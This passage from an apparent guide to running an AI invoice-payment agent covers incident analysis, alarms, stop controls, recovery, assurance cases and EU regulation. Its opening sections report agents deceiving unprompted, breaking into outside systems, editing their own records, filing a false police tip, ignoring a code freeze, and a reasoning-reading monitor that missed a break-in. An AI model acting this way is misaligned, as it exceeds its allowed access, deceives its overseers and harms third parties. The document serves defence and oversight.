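The model and the system around it are often both at fault for an incident, and a reviewer can assess each separately. The orchestration was at fault if a script that makes the worst possible calls could have caused the same harm. The model's conduct was at fault if a well-behaved model would have refrained in the same set-up.

| Incident | Fault in orchestration | Fault in conduct | What remains open |
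|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Open internet access with no live monitor; some tasks wrongly set up | Deception that nobody had asked for | When the agent understood that its targets were real |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Internet access left on by mistake; no statement of which systems were in scope | Reckless actions; evidence read in a way that favoured continuing | How far the stated beliefs matched the model's internal state |
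| The false police tip | Live form submission allowed; review came weeks later | An invented sighting sent to the police | Whether the model was only producing sample content, as Anthropic thinks |
| The deleted database | Write access to live data during a freeze | Ignoring the freeze; a false report about recovery | Why the agent did either |

In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That doesn't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. In August, AISI described its evidence on what the agent believed as mixed. Simple ignorance is a less likely explanation for the Claude Mythos 5 break-in that Anthropic studied, because the resampled runs changed little when the signs of a real target grew stronger.

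Different models behave differently in the same set-up. When Anthropic recreated part of its incidents as a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

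These accounts come mostly from the organisations whose systems failed. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of the four break-ins.

### Signals worth an alarm

Several of these agents went wrong after failing to complete a task in the permitted way. For the invoice assistant, repeated replanning is therefore worth watching for, along with the more obvious signs of fraud:

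| Signal | Possible cause | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a new or recently changed account | A fraudster has persuaded a clerk | Hold the payment until the finance manager has seen the record of the phone call |
| Several refused calls in one run | A hostile email or a broken tool | End the run and pass the invoice to a clerk |
| Repeated replanning, such as a fifth order lookup for one invoice | A task the assistant can't complete | Pause the run and ask a clerk |
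| Payments or model costs far above normal for the day | A loop, a batch of duplicates or fraud | Pause new payments |
| An email to an address in no supplier's record | A leak of prices | Hold the email |
| No payments by noon on a working day | A silent failure | Alert a clerk |
| A payment on the bank's statement with no matching trace | A stolen credential or a route that nobody logged | Freeze the queue and replace the credential |

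An untraced payment should never occur, so a single one is reason enough to stop everything. Most of the other signals can also have innocent causes. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, and an alarm catches 90% of the frauds but also goes off for 2% of genuine invoices. In 10,000 invoices there will be about two frauds and 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A clerk will soon start dismissing these alarms. Anthropic's reviewers had a similar problem when checking training environments, and in some cases dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives. The company should reserve its loudest alarm for events that almost never have an innocent explanation. The other alarms should hold only the payment in question until someone has looked at it.

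A monitor's inputs also affect what it catches. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three break-ins it had first disclosed, those that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. An alarm for the invoice assistant should therefore depend on tool calls and bank records, and investigators can use the model's explanation as background.

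A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy, because an alert sent after a payment has gone out can only start a recovery. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier for its own cyber evaluations that blocks a suspicious call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Stopping a run

A *budget*, such as a limit on turns, model costs or emails, can stop a run even if nobody has noticed a fault. Subagents should share the budget of the run that started them. Otherwise, an assistant with a limit of 50 turns could start ten subagents with 50 turns each. The payment server should enforce the limit on money, since it receives the payments from every run. With a ceiling of £20,000 a day, a fault that went unnoticed for 72 days, as the police tip did, could still cost £1.44 million. Instead of resuming the day after it reaches the ceiling, the server could stay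 stopped until the finance manager restarts it.

Cancelling a task often sets a flag that the framework checks only between steps, so the current step may still finish. The cancellation also has to reach every subagent and scheduled retry. With durable execution, the engine treats switching off the machine as a crash and may resume the run on another machine.

Revoking the assistant's access token works even if the framework ignores the cancellation, as long as the payment server checks a current list of valid tokens. None of these measures reverses an action that has already left the company:

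| Where the action is when a clerk presses "stop" | What can still stop it |
|---|---|
| The model has proposed a payment, and the framework hasn't run the call | Cancelling the run |
| The payment is in the payment server's queue | Freezing the queue; cancelling the run has no effect |
| The payment server has sent the request to the bank | Nothing inside the company; a clerk has to ask the bank |
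| The email server has sent a message | Nothing |

The stop button should therefore freeze the payment queue and outgoing email first, then revoke tokens and cancel runs. The assistant must have no access to the software behind the button. Any clerk should be able to press it, but only the finance manager should be able to restart the assistant. The company should also practise using the button on a quiet afternoon, with test payments at each stage in the table, because an untested button may well fail to stop payments at one of those stages.

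The assistant also needs a way to stop itself. In one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task. A "hand over to a clerk" tool that always works and ends the run would give the model an acceptable option when it cannot process an invoice. The model may not use the tool, so the limits are still needed.

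### Recovering, in order

If the untraced-payment alarm goes off, the order of the next steps matters, because repairing the system too early can destroy evidence and restarting it too early can repeat the harm.

1. *Contain the problem.* A clerk presses the stop button, and a developer replaces the bank credential and isolates the affected machines without wiping them. Someone phones the bank at once, since a recall gets less likely to succeed as the money moves on.

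2. *Preserve the evidence.* Before changing anything else, the developer copies the traces, checkpoints, supplier notes, prompts and settings to storage that the assistant can't write to. The agent that edited its earlier activity in AISI's test shows why the copies have to be out of its reach.

3. *Find every affected run.* The run that set off the alarm may not be the only one. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that also had internet access. In August, it found a break-in there that dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no further cases as severe. The company should search for the fraudster's account number, the email's ID and the tool version across all its records, including runs it believes had no access to payments.

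4. *Remove what the runs left behind.* This includes false supplier notes, summaries based on them, unused approvals and anything outside the company. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove such material.

5. *Repair the records.* A clerk compares the bank's statement with the payment database and the supplier records. Where they disagree about whether money moved, the statement is the better evidence. The clerk can then request refunds or make other compensating payments, and pay any invoices that the stoppage delayed.

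6. *Tell the people affected.* Harlow Paper needs to know if its payment will be late, and Dale Paper if a rival has received its prices. AISI contacted GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had approached. A first message can be short and needn't wait until the company understands the cause. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days after finding the false tip, once its technical review was complete, but the police could have checked their records for it sooner. Some notices also have legal deadlines.

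7. *Fix the cause and restart gradually.* The developer adds the incident to the test set, with variations. Anthropic reported that its new tools blocked every case in its October review, but those were the cases it already knew about, so the result reveals little about new ones. For the first week after the restart, the payment server could run with a lower daily ceiling while a clerk checks each payment before it leaves the queue.

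## Writing down what can be promised

Before anyone restarts the invoice assistant, a director will want to know whether it is safe. The company has code reviews, test counts and incident records, but it still has to show how this evidence supports an answer. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that others can look for weak steps.

### The parts of an assurance case

Safety engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. For the rule on large payments, the case would have five parts:

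- *Claim.* No payment that takes a supplier's seven-day total above £5,000 leaves without the finance manager's approval of that invoice and amount.
- *Argument.* Every payment goes through the payment server. Its code adds up the total and doesn't call the bank unless the server's own records contain the approval.
- *Evidence.* A developer has reviewed the code, and the scripted worst-case calls all failed to get a payment through.
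- *Assumptions.* Only the payment server holds the bank credential, only the finance manager can record an approval, and nobody has changed the limit since the review.
- *Defeaters.* These are reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

If an old script on a clerk's computer still has the bank credential, money can leave by another route and the claim is false. If the testers used last month's copy of the server, the claim may be true, but their results no longer support it. If they sent payments one at a time, the results are valid for single payments but don't show what happens when two arrive together.

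The assumptions also limit how sure anyone can be. Suppose a claim needs five assumptions, each independently 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five hold is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So even if no model output can break an enforced claim, the claim can still be wrong about one time in four. Checking who holds the bank credential may therefore strengthen the case more than running another thousand test emails.

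People can also complete an assurance case as paperwork without finding the real dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. The invoice company should ask someone who didn't build the assistant to try to disprove each claim. That person could start by asking how money could go missing even if all the evidence were genuine.

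### A statement for the invoice assistant

The full case may run to dozens of pages, but the director and the clerks need a short statement of its results. The figures in this one are invented.

```
system:   invoice assistant, release 14
covers:   invoices in English and in pounds
model:    one dated version, with no fallback
written:  December 5, 2026
expires:  March 5, 2027
owner:    head of accounts
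```

| Kind | Statement | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | No payment that takes a supplier's seven-day total above £5,000 leaves without the finance manager's approval | A change to the payment server's code, the limit, the approval login or the machines that hold the bank credential |
| Enforced | No model output can send money to an account outside the verified list | Any of those changes, or a change in who can edit the list |
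| Measured | In a random sample of 3,000 invoices from June to November, the assistant scheduled the wrong amount six times: 0.2%, with a true rate below 0.4% at 95% confidence. The sample contained no attacks | A new model, prompt, tool or framework version; a new kind of invoice; the expiry date |
| Excluded | The company does not promise that the assistant reads every invoice correctly | Nothing foreseeable |
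| Excluded | The company does not promise that the goods on a paid invoice arrived | A rule in the payment server that requires a warehouse receipt |
| Excluded | The company promises nothing once an intruder controls the payment server | A separate system, such as the bank's own limits, that the intruder can't change |

At 100 invoices a day, an error rate of 0.2% means about one wrong amount a week, and 0.4% means two. "99.8% accurate" is equally true, but few directors would picture a weekly mistake when they read it.

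The measured row also takes the most work to support. At two minutes per invoice, a clerk would need 100 hours to check all 3,000. The company could instead compare the assistant's amounts with what clerks paid at the time, but then any mistake they both made would count as correct. A claim about hostile emails would need its own row and probably a much earlier expiry date, since attackers can change their methods in a day.

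Software can detect some of the changes that invalidate a claim. The release script can store a hash of the prompt, tool definitions, settings and code, and block a release that doesn't match the statement. The statement also needs an expiry date, because the script can't detect that a new supplier sends blurred scans or that a provider has changed a model without renaming it.

The assistant's notes are a harder case, because they can change how it behaves even when nobody edits anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It advises the provider to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The invoice assistant is probably not high-risk under that law, but a reviewer could use the same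 inventory to check whether the statement leaves anything out.

### Dividing the responsibility

Five parties contribute to the assistant, and each can vouch for only part of it.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model versions, some safeguards | Accurate test results for a named version; notice of changes | Which tools and data the customer connects |
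| Framework maintainer | The loop, checkpoints, approval code | Features that work as documented; fixes for security flaws | Which settings the developer chose |
| Tool provider | The accounting system and its server | Permission checks on every call; honest tool descriptions | Why the assistant made a call |
| System developer | Prompts, tools, limits, tests | The assurance case | How staff will use the assistant under pressure |
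| Deploying organisation | Staff, approvals, verified accounts, monitoring | The decision to use it, and its effects on suppliers | What is inside the model |

The invoice company built its own assistant, so it is the party in the last two rows. If it had bought the assistant, the seller would be the system developer, and the most likely gap in responsibility would be between the seller and the company. For example, both might fail to check that people who have left the company can no longer approve payments. Even when all five parties have done their own work well, the parts may be unsafe together. One party has to answer for the combination, and in practice it has to be the system developer, because nobody else chooses all the parts.

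A company also needs to divide responsibility internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign up to its safety chapter to allocate four roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't bind the invoice company, but the division is worth copying. A director could oversee the risk, the head of accounts could own it, the developer could monitor it, and an internal auditor could check the other three.

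### What suppliers put in writing

Suppliers promise much less in their published documents than the table requires. LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK are released under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", without warranty. If a bug in the approval code lets a payment through, the licence gives the company no claim against the maintainer. Commercial terms for model access typically cap the supplier's liability and leave customers to check the outputs. A security policy usually explains how to report a flaw, and perhaps how soon someone will reply, but doesn't guarantee that the software has no flaws.

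A system card is more useful as evidence because it reports how a named model did in described tests. But the results are measured rates rather than guarantees, and they usually cover the model without the customer's tools. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined how often developers publish anything about the agent itself. They filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, using public information as of December 31, 2025.

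| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the largest gaps, with no information in 66% of their safety fields. These platforms often offer guardrails as optional modules and leave customers to set them up.

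HubSpot's page on its agent builder lists several compliance certifications and names the firm that penetration-tested the product, but gives no methods or results from that test. In an assurance case, a buyer could cite the page as evidence that a test took place, but that supports almost no further claim.

An empty field in the index doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources, only four of the 30 developers replied with substantive comments, and some may have published more during 2026. The index also excludes development frameworks, so it has no entry for LangGraph or CrewAI. Even so, Staufer and colleagues are right to warn that documents that cover only the model can give buyers false assurance. The company should ask suppliers for the missing results and run its own tests if they refuse.

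### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Act has no separate category for them. A British company can also fall under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output, for example when the assistant negotiates by email with a supplier in Dublin.

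The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start.

| Date | What applies | Effect on the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | None in normal use |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | The company can ask for documentation on the model's abilities and limits |
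| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure that people are dealing with AI | It should identify itself in its first message to a supplier, unless that is obvious |
| December 2, 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output from systems already on the market before August 2026 | The company should check whether its emails need marking |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Probably none |
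| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | None |

The answer "probably none" depends on what the company uses the assistant for. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose decides whether a system is high-risk, whether or not a human is involved. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But if a manager asked the assistant to score the accounts clerks on how well they handle its questions, it would be evaluating workers, which is on the list.

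A company that adds prompts and tools to someone else's model doesn't normally become responsible for the model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, the usual threshold is retraining the model with about a third of the computing power used to train the original. But the model developer's compliance doesn't cover the finished agent, as *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out. It was published by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that builds an agent and uses it under its own name may be both its *provider*, with the duties of a developer, and its *deployer*, with the duties of a user.

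The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The amended Act exempts free and open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from this duty. If a high-risk agent used LangGraph and a commercial model, its provider would need an agreement with the model developer but not with LangGraph's maintainers.

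A second duty applies when a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified in advance that nobody may make such a change, so a buyer should check the terms for this restriction. The regulation also makes breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

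The invoice company has no legal right to any of this for a system that isn't high-risk, but it can ask for the same three things in its contracts. It could also keep logs for at least six months, as deployers of high-risk systems generally must, because some frauds will be discovered only when a supplier complains about a missing payment.

### Who pays for a loss

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for lost money. JPMorgan, by comparison, makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes.

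The directive changes little for the invoice assistant, because only individuals can claim and a payment of £4,800 to the wrong account is a financial loss to a business. If the company had bought the assistant from a vendor, it would have to rely on its contract, which may well cap the vendor's liability below the loss. The directive matters more for an agent that could injure someone, such as one that adjusts the heating in a care home. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, so a maker without usable traces would find it hard to defend a claim.

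The Commission proposed a separate directive on claims that an AI developer or user was at fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from model to user. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. Until they agree, national law and contracts will settle most of these disputes.

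### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, communication between systems, and testing. NIST also asked the public about threats specific to agents, and published a concept paper on applying existing identity and access standards to agents. None of this is binding, but purchasing requirements and regulators' expectations of banks often draw on NIST's frameworks.

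NIST's proposed *control overlays* are closer to what the invoice company needs. An overlay selects controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. A developer could use an overlay as a reminder to limit credentials or record tool calls. But "standards alone will not prevent abuse", as the security executive Gunter Ollmann said in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), and the company would still have to show that its own controls work.

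### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, in which the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its work and corrects problems. It covers only the scope printed on it, which may be one product or one office. The auditor doesn't have to test the software, for example by sending a payment server two simultaneous payments, so two certified companies could have very different failure rates. The certificate also doesn't carry the legal presumption of compliance that the AI Act gives to harmonised European standards.

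AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, published in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for them. It combines a review of controls with adversarial tests of the agent, and the holder must repeat the tests at least every quarter. The tests make it better evidence of how an agent behaves than ISO/IEC 42001, but the results are still rates measured for the version and attacks tested. A vendor's certificate wouldn't cover a tool that the invoice company added the following week. Insurance can compensate the company for some losses, but it doesn't make the assistant less likely to cause them.

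In an assurance case, either certificate can support a claim about the supplier's practices. To support a claim about payments, the company needs the test report behind the certificate, including the version, the tools, the number of attempts and the failures. If the supplier won't share it, the certificate is useful mainly for choosing between suppliers.

### Whether an agent should pay invoices at all

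Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a description that hardly fits scheduling payments.

The agencies support their advice with scenarios and an argument about missing evidence, but give no failure rates or incident counts. They argue that reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions. Much of the research on testing supports them, since results vary between frameworks and adaptive attackers get past published defences. The break-ins and unsanctioned actions that became known after the guidance appeared in May 2026 also fit its warning that agents may behave unexpectedly.

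The guidance is less absolute than that sentence suggests. It most likely means that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and wait for better evidence before going further. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never given them, and it describes a gradual increase in access and autonomy. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced the guidance in a notice that emphasises denying agents broad access and doesn't mention the restriction to low-risk tasks.

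AAIF takes a more permissive view. Its opening example is an agent that issues refunds, and it advises companies to give an agent only the credentials it needs, require a person's approval before any action that could affect someone's money or rights, protect the records from later changes, and review every material change. It bases its case on what the AI Act permits and on ordinary engineering practice, and it offers no data on losses either. Many of its members also sell agents or related software.

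Enforced controls provide better evidence for wider use. Costa and colleagues' label checks stopped every attack in their tests, though a company still has to write the right policy. Monitoring provides weaker evidence, since even Anthropic's classifier missed about one in nine of the planted commands.

The two sides partly disagree about what to assess. The agencies' restriction applies to the task, and paying money is a risky task. Supporters of bounded agents assess the task together with its limits. The payment server lets even a hijacked model pay only verified suppliers, from whom the company can usually recover an overpayment. On that basis, letting the assistant make small payments seems reasonable.

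Email is different because the company can't undo a leak of prices, and only a fallible reviewer or classifier checks the messages that the assistant writes freely. The agencies' caution is sound for email, and for any company that can't enforce its payment rules outside the model.

Settling the matter would take a comparison of a year's losses at companies with bounded agents and at similar companies where clerks make the payments, and neither side has one. Clerks also misread invoices and fall for fraud. The invoice company can collect a little of this evidence itself by following the agencies' advice on gradual deployment. For the first month, the assistant could prepare payments while clerks still read and pay every invoice independently. That would give about 2,100 comparisons at little extra cost, and if the assistant got every amount right, its true error rate would probably be below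 0.14%. The company could then let the assistant pay invoices under £500, and return to clerk-only payments if errors exceed a preset limit.
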